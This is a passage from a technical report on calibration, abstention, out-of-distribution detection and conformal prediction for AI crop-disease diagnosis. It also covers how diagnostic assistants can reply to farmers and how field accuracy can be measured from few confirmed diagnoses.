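A temperature fitted on laboratory images fails in the field because it corrects only the overconfidence present in those images. The network was right on nearly all PlantVillage photos and almost certain about them, so there was hardly anything to correct. The fitted temperature of 1.18 lowered the ECE on PlantDoc only from 0.477 to 0.440.

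Fitting the temperature on 199 PlantDoc images lowered the ECE to 0.365, but the network's average confidence was still 69%, while its accuracy was 32%. The search for the best temperature may have stopped too early. Xiang and colleagues also averaged five networks, four of them made by training the first one further. The averaged networks had almost the same accuracy (31%) and uncorrected ECE (0.476), but their fitted temperature was 4.10 and their ECE fell to 0.063. Xiang and colleagues credit the averaging for this improvement, but the networks were so alike that a better temperature for the single network could probably have achieved much of it.

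Calibrating a model's confidence on local photos still leaves other errors. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies ambiguous labels as one source. If six out of ten experts diagnose a leaf with Septoria leaf spot and the collection keeps only that label, the calibration treats a doubtful diagnosis as certain.

### Answering fewer photos

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of photos that get an answer, and should lower the error rate among the answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the 500 photos with the highest confidence scores, 75% of the next 300 and 40% of the last 200. The table uses the same costs as before, 50 for a wrong answer and 10 for a referral.

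| Photos answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 220 | 22% | 11,000 |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 100 | 12.5% | 7,000 |
| The 500 most confident | 50% | 25 | 5% | 6,250 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 10,000 |

Answering half the photos and referring the rest costs least, while answering all of them costs more than referring all of them. The saving comes entirely from ranking the photos by the classifier's confidence, which separates those it gets right from those it gets wrong.

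The ranking barely worked after the move from PlantVillage to PlantDoc. The next table gives the error rate on the photos each model answered, for ResNet-50 and for the best single network that Xiang and colleagues tested, which had one trained layer on top of DINOv2's unchanged image features. They ranked photos by confidence for ResNet-50 and by the energy score, explained below, for DINOv2.

| Coverage | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
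|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| About 80% | 64.3% | 52.0% |
| About 50% | 59.4% | 47.4% |

If a wrong answer costs 50 and a referral costs 10, an answer is worth giving only if the error rate is below 20%. Even on the half of the photos where DINOv2 is more confident, its answers would cost about 24 each on average, so a farmer would do better with a tool that referred every photo.

Xiang and colleagues also tried to choose thresholds that would limit the error to between 5% and 15%. With these thresholds, the ResNet-50 answered 0.29% of the photos, about five of 1,882, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. A threshold chosen on laboratory images to give 80% coverage also failed, giving 5.1% on PlantDoc, because the network's confidence on laboratory images is so high that the threshold is extremely close to 100%.

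This is close to a worst case. The network had not trained on any field images, and some of PlantDoc's labels are wrong, so a few of the confident answers counted as errors may have been correct. But the leaves were already cropped, which makes the task easier.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. If it gives 60% confidence to two equally common kinds of photo and is right on 90% of one and 30% of the other, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the two. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that confidence is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain if it equals the chance of being right for every photo. That is a much stronger condition than a low expected calibration error (ECE).

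Heng and Soh propose scoring each input by whether its features inside the network lie closer to those of training examples the network classified correctly or to those of examples it got wrong. Combining this distance score with one based on the network's output did better than existing methods on standard image and text benchmarks whose inputs differed from the training data. A network trained on PlantVillage would have very few mistakes to compare with, so a developer would probably have to collect its errors in the field first.

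### Photos unlike anything in the training set

The model should also decline photos that fit none of its classes, such as those of a hand or an unlisted crop. The simplest test rejects a photo when the model's highest confidence for any class is low, but softmax can give a high confidence even to a photo that matches every class poorly.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

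```
energy = −T × log( sum over all classes k of exp(s_k / T) )
```

With T = 1, the tomato leaf's scores of 5, 3 and 1 give an energy of −5.1. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 produce the same three confidences but an energy of +4.9. A high energy means that the photo matched no class well, so the developer sets a limit above which the model declines to answer.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compares such scores on a ResNet-18 trained to sort photos of apple leaves, taken in natural conditions, into five classes. The unfamiliar photos showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar photo gets a more suspicious score than a random apple leaf photo. Random guessing would give 0.5.

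| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, same network | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Energy score after further training | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "none of these" class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The classifier's highest confidence was no better than chance at telling a car from an apple leaf. The plain energy score did practically the same, as the first two rows of the table show, though Shah calls it a meaningful improvement. The large gain came from further training on 1,600 photos of unrelated objects, which raised the energy scores of such photos and lowered those of apple leaves.

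Shah leaves the "none of these" class out of the ranking, arguing that developers rarely have photos already marked as unfamiliar. But the energy training used the same 1,600 marked photos. On this evidence, a "none of these" class is the sensible first choice, and it is also the simplest to build.

Energy scores also did well on weeds. In *WeedNet*, Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise 1,593 weed species, mostly from photos that members of the public had uploaded to the nature site iNaturalist. Its energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.958 and sorted 89.6% of them correctly. However, the paper also reports a false positive rate of 0.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, which would mean that more than 95% of the images were sorted correctly, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

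### An unknown disease on a known crop

A classifier can reject a photograph of a car more easily than a tomato leaf with a disease missing from its training set. The leaf has the same shape, colour and background as the tomato leaves the network was trained on, and its spots may resemble those of a known disease. A "none of these" class trained on cars and furniture therefore gives little help with unfamiliar diseases.

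Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, trained networks on PlantVillage's 12 classes of healthy leaves and treated all 26 diseases as unknown. A vision transformer using the energy score, with a cut-off that accepted 95% of healthy leaves, also accepted 6% of diseased leaves as familiar. When trained on only two photos per class, it accepted 72% of them.

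Dong and colleagues then averaged the energy score with two measures of how closely a photo resembled its nearest training photo, one from the trained network and one from the original pretrained network. The share of diseased leaves that were not flagged fell to 1.7% when they used all the training photos and to 34% when they used two per class. The pretrained network probably helps because it still responds to features that were not useful in training on healthy leaves and may have been lost.

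These results are weak evidence of how the networks would perform on farms. The networks may have relied on lighting that correlates with the labels in PlantVillage instead of on the leaf spots. Separating sick leaves from healthy ones is also easier than separating an unknown disease from a known one, which a tool that already covers several tomato diseases must do.

On PlantDoc, the scores did much worse. Xiang and colleagues left 490 leaves from seven classes out of training. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the ResNet-50 rejected 45.7% of these leaves but also 37.8% of leaves from the known classes. If 100 of every 1,000 photos showed an unknown disease, the model would answer about 54 of them and 560 of the others. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of unknown diseases only from 10% to 8.8%. The energy score raised the AUC only from 0.58 to 0.61, and DINOv2 with the energy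 score reached 0.76.

Another approach is to check whether several networks disagree, on the theory that their predictions will differ more for something none of them was trained on. Xiang and colleagues' five ResNet-50s disagreed slightly less about unknown diseases than about known ones. This may be because four of them started from the first one's weights and made the same mistakes.

The approach worked better in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026), which tested a model that maps crops from satellite images. When the team used the model outside its normal season, accuracy fell but confidence stayed high, and confident errors covered 12% to 51% of the affected scenes. The team then ran the model repeatedly with random parts of its final layers switched off, and the uncertainty calculated from these runs rose in all eight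 off-season comparisons. The method may work less well for an unknown leaf disease, which might change only a few spots in an image, whereas a wrong season changes the whole image.

### A set of diagnoses with a chosen success rate

A model can return a short list of possible diagnoses instead of giving a single answer or abstaining. Conformal prediction sets the length of each list so that the lists contain the true diagnosis at a rate the developer picks, such as 90%.

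1. Set aside n diagnosed photos that the network did not train on, called the calibration cases.

2. Calculate a strangeness score for each one, for instance 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct diagnosis.

3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives this formula. With 99 cases, it is the 90th score.

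4. For a new photo, calculate the strangeness of every class and put each class that does not exceed the threshold on the list.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the list includes every class with a confidence of at least 15%, so the tomato leaf's list would contain only early blight. If the 90th score were 0.90, the cutoff would drop to 10%, and the list would also include late blight, at 11.7%.

If the new photo comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its strangeness score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (Melki, Diallo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a weak network can still reach 90% set coverage, the share of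 lists that contain the true label, but its lists will be longer.

The argument requires calibration cases like the photos the tool will be used on, and it can fail badly if the tool is calibrated on laboratory images instead. Xiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 was so confident and so often right on PlantVillage images that a threshold set on them for a 90% guarantee would admit only classes with a confidence above about 95%, so no list could contain more than the top class. On PlantDoc the top class was right 32% of the time, so the lists would contain the true disease at most 32% of the time, despite the 90% guarantee.

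Even with suitable calibration cases, the 90% guarantee is an average over all photos. Lists could contain the true diagnosis for 97% of the common mosaic disease cases and 30% of the rare bacterial blight cases and still meet the target. To guarantee 90% for each disease, developers calculate a separate threshold from that disease's calibration cases. With n cases, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, so each disease needs at least nine cases. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth score, which does not exist, so the disease must go on every list to keep the guarantee. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases.

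Nine cases are a bare minimum. The threshold is then the score of the strangest of the nine, so it varies a lot with which photos the developer happened to collect. Set coverage for the class averages 90% over many such collections, but about one collection in ten would give less than 77%. With 99 cases, coverage would usually stay within about six percentage points of 90%. The 90% average also depends on a new photo resembling the calibration photos at least as closely as they resemble each other, so nine photos of the same plant count for much less than nine photos of different plants.

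Many collections have too few images of rare diseases to meet even the minimum for calibration. The smallest class in CropCop has 28 images, and Ahmed and Abbas held out 15% of the collection for validation, which leaves about four images of that class for calibration.

### Conformal prediction on new farms

The best agricultural test so far is on weeds. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (Melki, Bombrun and colleagues, 2025) used 510,600 images from 21 farms in France and other European countries. Each image showed one of four crops, a weed or bare ground, and the task was to decide whether to spray that spot. Three of the five authors work for the French company EXXACT Robotics, which owns the images.

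On new images from the farms that had supplied the training data, the classifier alone recognised 82% of the weeds. With a separate threshold for the weed class, 90% of the weeds had "weed" on their list of possible labels. Spraying every spot with "weed" on its list would treat 40% of the area, in fields where 29% of the spots had weeds. Spraying only where "weed" was the sole label would cut the area to 25% but catch only 70% of the weeds.

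The team then applied the same thresholds, without retraining, to ten farms in a newer collection. Average set coverage for weeds was again 90%, but coverage on individual farms ranged from 78% to 94%, and three farms fell below the target. On the worst of them, the sprayer would miss 22% of the weeds, more than twice the intended rate. The rule could also spray too much. On one farm where 24% of the spots had weeds, it caught 94% of them by spraying 69% of the field.

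The average held up because the shift was mild for weeds, the class that mattered. Without the lists, the classifier recognised 82% of the weeds on both the old and new farms, though its recall on rapeseed fell from 85% to 45%. Disease classifiers that lose half their macro-F1 on new farms, as Shibuya's did on cucumber, would fall much further short of the guarantee.

WeedNet's lists contained the right species 94.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. Shen and colleagues also tested the model, without further training, on nine outside collections of weed images taken by agricultural researchers. Its top answer was right 26% to 72% of the time on these collections, compared with 91% on its own test images, so its lists would probably contain the right species less than 94.7% of the time on them too.

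### How little evidence there is on farmer photos

None of these abstention tests used photos that farmers took to get a diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues used cropped web images, Shah used a research collection of apple leaves, and Dong and colleagues' main test used laboratory images. *AgriSense* (2026), which covers disease diagnosis in a virtual greenhouse, plots error against coverage for PlantVillage images but cautions that the result "is not an implemented treatment abstention policy".

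Existing services already abstain, but without a published error rate. FarmerChat does so through its quality check, and Hampf and colleagues left Plantix photos with a confidence below 0.5 out of their disease map. Individual mistakes may matter less on a map than in advice to a farmer. If a wrong answer costs 50 and abstaining costs 10, a cut-off of 0.5 would be too low for such advice even with perfectly calibrated confidences, because an answer at 50% confidence has an expected cost of 25.

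A developer therefore has to set the temperature, the cut-off and the conformal thresholds using confirmed local cases rather than copy them from the literature. Without such cases, the tool has no sound basis for giving a farmer a confidence score.

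## What a diagnostic assistant should say when it is unsure

A farmer who has photographed a sick plant must soon decide whether to spray, pull up plants, wait or ask someone. A farmer who waits a day can still spray, but one who pulls up healthy cassava loses that season's roots. An assistant can therefore help without naming the disease, for example by advising against pulling anything up yet.

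A correct diagnosis can also be of little help. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a paper on an advisory system for extension work in Ghana, notes that identifying a pest does not tell a farmer which active ingredient to use, how to apply it or what precautions to take.

### Six replies to one potato leaf

Mooraj and colleagues show a potato leaf from the AgriPath collection that CLIP scored 45% for late blight, 42% for early blight, and 13% for the other 63 classes combined. The two blights look alike on this leaf but need different treatment.

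The simplest reply is to give only the top diagnosis, late blight. Even if the confidences are accurate, that reply would be wrong 55% of the time, and the farmer would not learn that early blight was almost as likely. A list of both blights would contain the right answer 87% of the time, but the farmer would still have to choose a treatment.

The value of the short list depends on whether one action suits both diseases. The table gives the expected cost of several actions, using the previous section's invented costs of 400 for untreated late blight, 30 for a spray and 10 for a referral. The other assumptions are that untreated early blight costs 60, that the other 13% of cases need no treatment, and that late blight does half its damage during a week's wait.

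| What the farmer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 205 |
| Sprays against early blight only | 210 |
| Sprays against late blight only | 55 |
| Uses a spray that works against both | 30 |
| Follows an adviser who replies the same day | 36 |
| Follows an adviser who replies after a week | 126 |

Some fungicides protect against both blights. If the farmer can buy one, the assistant does not need to tell the two diseases apart. If the farmer cannot buy one, asking an adviser is cheapest, provided the reply comes quickly. If the reply would take a week, the farmer does better to spray against late blight now.

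Asking for another photo works best when the request says what to photograph. Here it could be the underside of the leaf, where late blight often grows a white fuzz in damp weather. Suppose the new photo shows a sign that is three times as common with late blight as with anything else. The chance of late blight would then be:

```
0.45 × 3 / (0.45 × 3 + 0.42 + 0.13) = 0.71
```

That is still below the 80% needed for a single answer under the previous section's costs. A second photo of the same spots in the same light would add much less, because the model would probably repeat its mistake. This is one reason to check several leaves, as Nuru does. More photos are also pointless if they cannot change the farmer's decision. If one spray works against both blights, a photo that settled the diagnosis would save only the needless spray in the 13% of cases with neither blight, which is worth about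 4.

The assistant could also ask about the field. Late blight spreads fastest in cool, wet weather, so the past week's weather is useful evidence, and an app may be able to look it up. PapaDX, a potato app released in August 2026, offers photo diagnosis with confidence ratings as well as weather-based alerts of disease risk, according to Potato News Today's *PapaDX brings AI-assisted potato crop diagnosis and weather alerts to the field* (2026).

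Whichever blight it is, the farmer can safely water the soil instead of the leaves, keep infected foliage away from healthy plants and check the neighbouring rows. None of this will stop late blight in wet weather, so the assistant should also say when to act, for example by telling the farmer to look again tomorrow and spray at once if the patches have grown. If the assistant refers the farmer to a human adviser, it can pass on the photo and the two candidate diseases so that the adviser does not have to start again.

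### What assistants now offer

FarmerChat relies on two outside services. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the quality of each photo, and Plantix then names the crop and the problem and rates the diagnosis "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Ganesh and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, report that they cannot set a confidence threshold or choose what happens to a weak answer, such as sending it to a person. The service withheld 28% of submitted photos from diagnosis, and Plantix named no crop in 27% of those it received. Digital Green did not choose either rate. Only 52% of submitted photos ended up with a named crop. The quality check rejected 45% of the photos from India but only 18% of those from Kenya.

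The team has tested replacements that would let it control the thresholds. One is a vision-language model that can request a specific follow-up photo. For suspected fall armyworm on maize, for example, it requested a close-up of the inside of the whorl, the funnel of young leaves where the larvae feed.

The model requested another photo in 57.5% of 10,335 test cases. It named the crop and the problem correctly in 2,452 cases, according to labels from a panel of AI models, but still requested a photo in 1,288 of them (53%), so a request is a poor sign that the diagnosis is wrong. Ganesh and colleagues defend the requests on the grounds that an agronomist would want these photos before recommending treatment. Taking another photo is a minor delay for a farmer standing beside the plant, but a farmer who has already walked home may give up.

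KrishokTech, a Bengali advisory system from North South University in Dhaka, has more explicit rules. Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, describe what it does in several situations:

- If a farmer asks which pesticide to use without naming the crop, it shows a choice of crops, some non-chemical advice and the option of a referral.
- If the crop in a photo is unclear, it offers the two likeliest crops or, at lower confidence, asks for another photo.
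- If the photo shows rice but the question is about potatoes, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one.
- If the question concerns a high-risk chemical such as paraquat, it gives the number of a farmers' call centre.
- If its draft answer contains a dose that its reference texts do not support, it deletes the sentence.

The rules worked well in the team's own tests. The system stopped all 30 questions that named no crop and let through all 170 that did. It caught 453 of 454 mismatches between photo and text (the team had constructed 400 of the 454) and removed 114 of 118 wrong doses the team had inserted. However, the photo rules deal with doubt about the crop, and the potato leaf would probably pass them all because only its disease is in doubt.

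State governments in India are offering similar services to millions of people, and the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes two of them. KATHIR, in Kerala, will let farmers upload photos of damaged crops for guidance on possible diseases once its rollout is complete. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in Maharashtra with more than three million downloads, answers spoken or typed questions and shows its sources. A farmer can use the source to check advice on late blight, but this does not help if the diagnosis is wrong and the plant has early blight.

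### Answers that match no disease

An assistant that writes its own answers can fail in ways that a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot. In AgriPath, Mooraj and colleagues found answers that named invented crops, such as "icelandic raspberry" and "icicle apple". Other answers named real crops that were not in the collection, such as banana and sage, or paired a listed crop with a disease to form a class that does not exist. Some, such as "leaf_spot" and "tomato_spot", were too vague to match a single class. Of the unusable outputs, 39.7% were blank.

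Such outputs made up 0.2% or less of the total for all three models after training on both laboratory and field images. Their share rose to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the team trained it on field images alone and tested it on both kinds.

Software can catch blank answers and vague labels fairly easily by comparing each answer with a list of crops and diseases. If the answer is blank, the app can ask for another photo. A vague label may be the most accurate description of an unclear photo. The benchmark counts "tomato_spot" as wrong, but an app could turn it into a short list of the tomato diseases that cause spots. An answer that names a real but incorrect disease is more dangerous because it passes these checks.

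### Do current models ask for what is missing?

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real questions that people sent to Ask Extension, a service through which American university experts advise the public. Many of the questions come from gardeners, so the test is only a rough guide to smallholders' needs. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, correctly identified the plant, pest or disease 43.9% of the time when it had no list of options. Giving it the location and date raised that by only 1.6 percentage points.

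In another part of the test, the model is given a conversation that ends with the user's message and must either answer or ask for a missing fact. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, and 65.5% when prompted to reason step by step. A simple statistical classifier trained on such conversations reached about 70%. Given a list of the known and missing facts, the classifier reached 89% and a fixed rule reached 98%, which suggests that the hard part is identifying which fact is missing.

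Developers can do some of that work in advance by listing the facts each kind of advice requires. KrishokTech, for example, checks for a crop name. This check is reliable because it looks for one fact, but a list covering growth stage, recent sprays and weather would be harder to build.

*AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let models gather evidence on cases from MIRAGE before answering. A model could enlarge parts of the photo, search a collection of reference cases and look up management advice, but it could not question the farmer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 2.63 out of 4 for its answers. Access to the tools raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score only from 1.27 to 1.44. In 14% of 8,188 cases, the larger Qwen3-VL-8B gave an acceptable answer without adequate evidence. Another AI model scored the answers, though its scores agreed well with an agricultural expert's on 40 cases.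 Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

Models also tend to choose a wrong answer when no listed answer is right. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with downloadable weights. The multiple-choice questions included "none of the above" and "I don't know" as options. When the team removed the correct class and left plausible alternatives, five of the eight models chose a wrong class more often than "none of the above". "I don't know" made up at most 8.4% of any model's answers and was about equally common whether or not the correct class was listed. The models used it more when the options were similar, which would be sensible for the potato leaf but does not help with an unlisted disease.

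Asking a model the same question several times gives a rough warning that its answer may be wrong. Depending on the model, multiple-choice answers were right 41% to 68% of the time when three runs agreed, and 26% to 37% of the time when the answer changed between runs. Agreement is a useful signal, but it is far too weak to justify spraying on its own.

Declining more often does not guarantee better answers either. On Ganesh and colleagues' photos, Claude Opus 4.8 named a disease in 35% of the cases that had a panel diagnosis, and 72% of those answers matched the panel's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a disease in 72% of those cases, and 68% of its answers matched. Opus answered about half as often, but its match rate was only four percentage points higher. The comparison is loose because these are different models and both had voted on the panel.

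### How farmers might read "likely"

There seems to be no published study of how farmers act on a percentage, a word such as "likely", a coloured warning or a refusal to answer. Reza and colleagues state that they did not measure their system's effect on farmers' decisions, and Mooraj and colleagues list testing trust with farmers as future work. Psychologists' studies of how the public reads weather forecasts and medical risks can suggest designs to try, but a farmer who must pay for a spray faces different costs.

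Words like "likely" hide differences in probability that matter to the decision. An app could call late blight "likely" at 45% because it ranked first, and a farmer might think the diagnosis was settled. Such words can also mislead systematically. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Qwen overused the "high risk" label by 3.5 percentage points on one dataset and 14.4 on another.

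Percentages are more precise, but some farmers could think "45%" means that 45% of the leaf is diseased. A colour requires no reading but is just as ambiguous, since red might mean a dangerous disease or an unreliable diagnosis. A phrase such as "nine out of ten plants that look like this have one of two blights" may be clearer, provided the developer has checked the figure on local cases.

Developers could settle much of this with a trial. They could show farmers the same cases with randomly assigned forms of reply, then visit a week later to see who sprayed, who waited and who asked for help. The trial should also include refusals, because the harm a refusal does depends on how farmers respond to it.

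### Where a refusal sends the farmer

A diagnostic assistant has the strongest reason to withhold a diagnosis when a wrong one would do serious harm. Part of that harm is lost trust, because a farmer who stops believing the app also stops benefiting from its correct answers. But a farmer who gets no diagnosis still has a sick plant and may act on their own judgement.

*Mobile community sensing with smallholder farmers in a developing nation* (2019) compared cassava farmers' diagnoses with experts' on about 7,500 photos and found that the farmers were often wrong. They recognised 71% of brown streak cases, but only 28% of the plants they diagnosed with brown streak had it. They identified green mite damage very poorly.

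The previous section's rule, which says to answer when the chance of being right exceeds 1 − R / W, can take this into account. W is the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis and R the cost of a referral. If no referral is available and the farmer's own diagnosis is right with probability q, then refusing costs (1 − q) × W, and the threshold becomes:

```
1 − (1 − q) × W / W = q
```

The assistant should then answer whenever its diagnosis is more likely to be right than the farmer's. If q is 28%, even the potato leaf's 45% would be enough. But the rule assumes that a wrong diagnosis does equal harm whether it comes from the assistant or the farmer, and a farmer may act more hastily on a diagnosis from a trusted app than on their own guess.

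A refusal may also send the farmer to a pesticide seller, who profits from a sale. Farmers often lack other advice. Pethe reports that in 2019 only about 42% of India's farming households got technical advice from any source during the main season. Nobody seems to have measured how often a refusal leads to an unnecessary purchase. An assistant can reduce the risk by saying what not to buy. For instance, if a plant has either a virus or a nitrogen shortage, the assistant can advise against buying a fungicide without knowing which it is.

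The best reply therefore depends on who can take the case.

| Who can take a referral | Reply that suits the setting |
|---|---|
| An adviser by phone | Refer when no single action fits the candidates, and send the photo and the short list |
| An officer who arrives after some days | Give safe advice now, and refer before costly or irreversible steps |
| Almost nobody | Give the short list and the action that fits most of it, ask for more photos, and keep referrals for unknown or fast-spreading problems |
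| Only a pesticide seller | Do the same, and say which products would not help |

KrishokTech refers farmers in Bangladesh to a farmers' call centre, and India has its Kisan Call Centres. *How AI is helping Nigerian farmers tackle crop diseases, improve farm decisions* (Alo, 2026) reports that some farmers in Nigeria wait days for an agronomist to visit. Kenya has about 5,000 farmers per officer. If each farmer sent one photo a season and one in five were referred, each officer would have 1,000 cases, or ten visits a day over 100 working days. At India's average of about 1,150 farmers per officer, it would be two or three visits a day.

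Referring cases to advisers by phone takes far fewer people than field visits. FarmerChat sent 46,869 photos for diagnosis in the month to 24 July 2026. If it passed a fifth of them to advisers who spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 780 hours, or five full-time staff, though covering several countries and languages would require more. If each of those cases needed a half-day visit instead, the work would take more than 200 officers.

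Average ratios also don't show which farmers get visits. According to Pethe, Indian government officers are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare, and women and farmers in remote areas are also less likely to receive advice. Telling these farmers to "contact your extension officer" may not help them. A service could instead group similar unresolved photos from one village, send an officer to a single field, and share the diagnosis with the neighbours, warning them that their plants may have a different problem.

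## How to measure accuracy in the field when few diagnoses are confirmed

A developer needs to know how often the tool is right on its users' photos before setting a sensible confidence threshold. Measuring this takes confirmed diagnoses, each of which requires a laboratory test or an expert's time. A few hundred of them can be enough to estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points or can leave it almost unknown, depending on which photos the developer picks and who checks them.

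### Which photos to check

The developer should draw the sample at random from the service's log of incoming photos, across the whole season and all the districts the tool serves. Hand-picked test sets tend to leave out difficult cases. When Ganesh and colleagues compared seven systems on FarmerChat photos, they kept only photos that showed one of the 20 most common crops and had a recorded prediction from every system. This removed 12.5% of the candidates, all of which Plantix had declined. The comparison between systems is fair, but it leaves out photos that farmers sent and that were probably harder than the rest.

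Photos from one farm resemble each other, so a tool that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the result on one photo gives no clue to the others from that farm, and 1 if the tool is always right on some farms and always wrong on the rest. With n photos, m from each farm, the sample is worth this many independent photos:

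```
effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

If r, the correlation between results on photos from the same farm, is 0.2, then 300 photos, 20 from each of 15 farms, are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 63, independent photos. An accuracy of 80% then has a margin of error of about 10 points, not the 4.5 that the usual formula gives for 300 photos. The table compares other ways to collect photos, with the same accuracy and correlation.

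| Photos | Farms | Worth in independent photos | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 63 | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 15 | 72 | 9 points |
| 300 | 60 | 167 | 6 points |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 4.5 points |
| 180 | 1 | 5 | 35 points |

Checking 1,500 photos instead of 300 on the same 15 farms gains one point, while spreading the 300 over 60 farms gains four. Farmers' photos already come from many farms, so checking one photo per farm adds no work if experts judge from the picture. If someone must travel to collect a leaf for PCR, five photos on each of 60 farms may be a better compromise.

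The assumed correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. At 80% average accuracy, it means accuracy on individual farms typically differs from the average by about 18 points. The five farms in the earlier example, with accuracies from 50% to 90%, would give a correlation of about 0.14. A developer can estimate the correlation from the first round of checks and use it to plan the next.

The last row of the table resembles the peach study by Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues. All 180 of their local leaves came from a single two-hectare orchard with one variety of tree, and 73 of them came from only 26 photos. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a single farm, so the true margin for other orchards is unknown. The field test of Pagaduan's cacao app has a simpler problem, its small sample. The app agreed with one technician on 16 of 19 pods, or 84.2%, and Wilson's formula, which suits small samples,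 puts the 95% interval at 62% to 94%.

### Checking rare diseases without distorting the score

A random sample of photos contains few cases of rare diseases. Developers can check more cases by sampling some groups of photos more heavily, then weight the results from each group by the group's true size. In the example below, each of a season's 10,000 photos belongs to one group, and experts check 100 photos from each group.

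| Group | Photos in the season | Checked | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident diagnosis of a common problem | 8,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Low-confidence diagnosis | 1,500 | 100 | 50 |
| Diagnosis of bacterial blight, a rare disease | 500 | 100 | 40 |

The tool was right on 180 of the 300 checked photos, or 60%, but this figure gives the difficult groups far too much influence. The weighted score is:

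```
0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.815
```

Checking 100 photos from each of the three diagnosis groups estimates overall accuracy with a margin of error of 5.0 points, slightly worse than the 4.4 points from a plain random sample of 300. But it also shows that a blight diagnosis is right about 40% of the time, give or take 10 points. A random sample would have contained only about 15 blight diagnoses, leaving a margin of 25 points. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy should instead check about 212, 66 and 22 photos from the three groups, which gives more checks to groups that are large or hard to predict and lowers the overall margin to 3.8 points.

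Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because the cases that the tool missed are scattered through the large groups. Here the tool found about 200 true cases of blight (40% of 500). Suppose the experts also found one case among the 100 confident photos and two among the 100 low-confidence ones. Each confident photo in the sample represents 80 in the log, and each low-confidence photo represents 15, so the tool missed about 80 + 30 cases:

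```
recall = 200 / (200 + 80 + 30) = 65%
```

If the sample had missed that one confident photo, the estimate would have been 200 / 230, or 87%. Macro-F1 has the same weakness, and it tends to be lower than accuracy. The best disease model that Ganesh and colleagues tested was right on 78% of photos but had a macro-F1 of only 42%. To measure recall for a disease as rare as blight, it is usually better for a developer to send collectors to farms with a known outbreak, and to report that recall separately from the accuracy on everyday photos.

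### When the experts are wrong

Experts will do most of the checking, and they make mistakes. In the test on 75 cassava plants by Mrisho and colleagues, their diagnoses of brown streak matched PCR 81% of the time. Suppose that a tool need only say whether a plant has brown streak, that it is right 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. It agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong:

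```
0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.75
```

The tool is more accurate than the experts judging it, yet it scores 75% against their diagnoses. A perfect tool would score 81%. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes the same bias in medicine, where ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look worse than it is. The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. A tool that had learned all of the experts' mistakes from their training labels would score 100% while being right 81% of the time.

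If the experts' accuracy e is known and the mistakes really are unrelated, the developer can reverse the calculation:

```
true accuracy = (agreement + e − 1) / (2e − 1) = (0.748 + 0.81 − 1) / 0.62 = 0.90
```

This is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

```
true share = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
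```

The cassava experts had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84% for brown streak, and 86% and 98% for mosaic disease. If they diagnosed each disease in 30% of a district's plants, the corrected shares would be about 22% for brown streak and 33% for mosaic disease. If they diagnosed brown streak in only 10% of plants, the corrected share would be negative, because their false alarms alone should produce more positives than that.

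The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimate of e. With 75 plants, the experts' true accuracy on brown streak could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 88%. Over that range, 75% agreement gives a corrected accuracy for the classifier of 83% to more than 100%.

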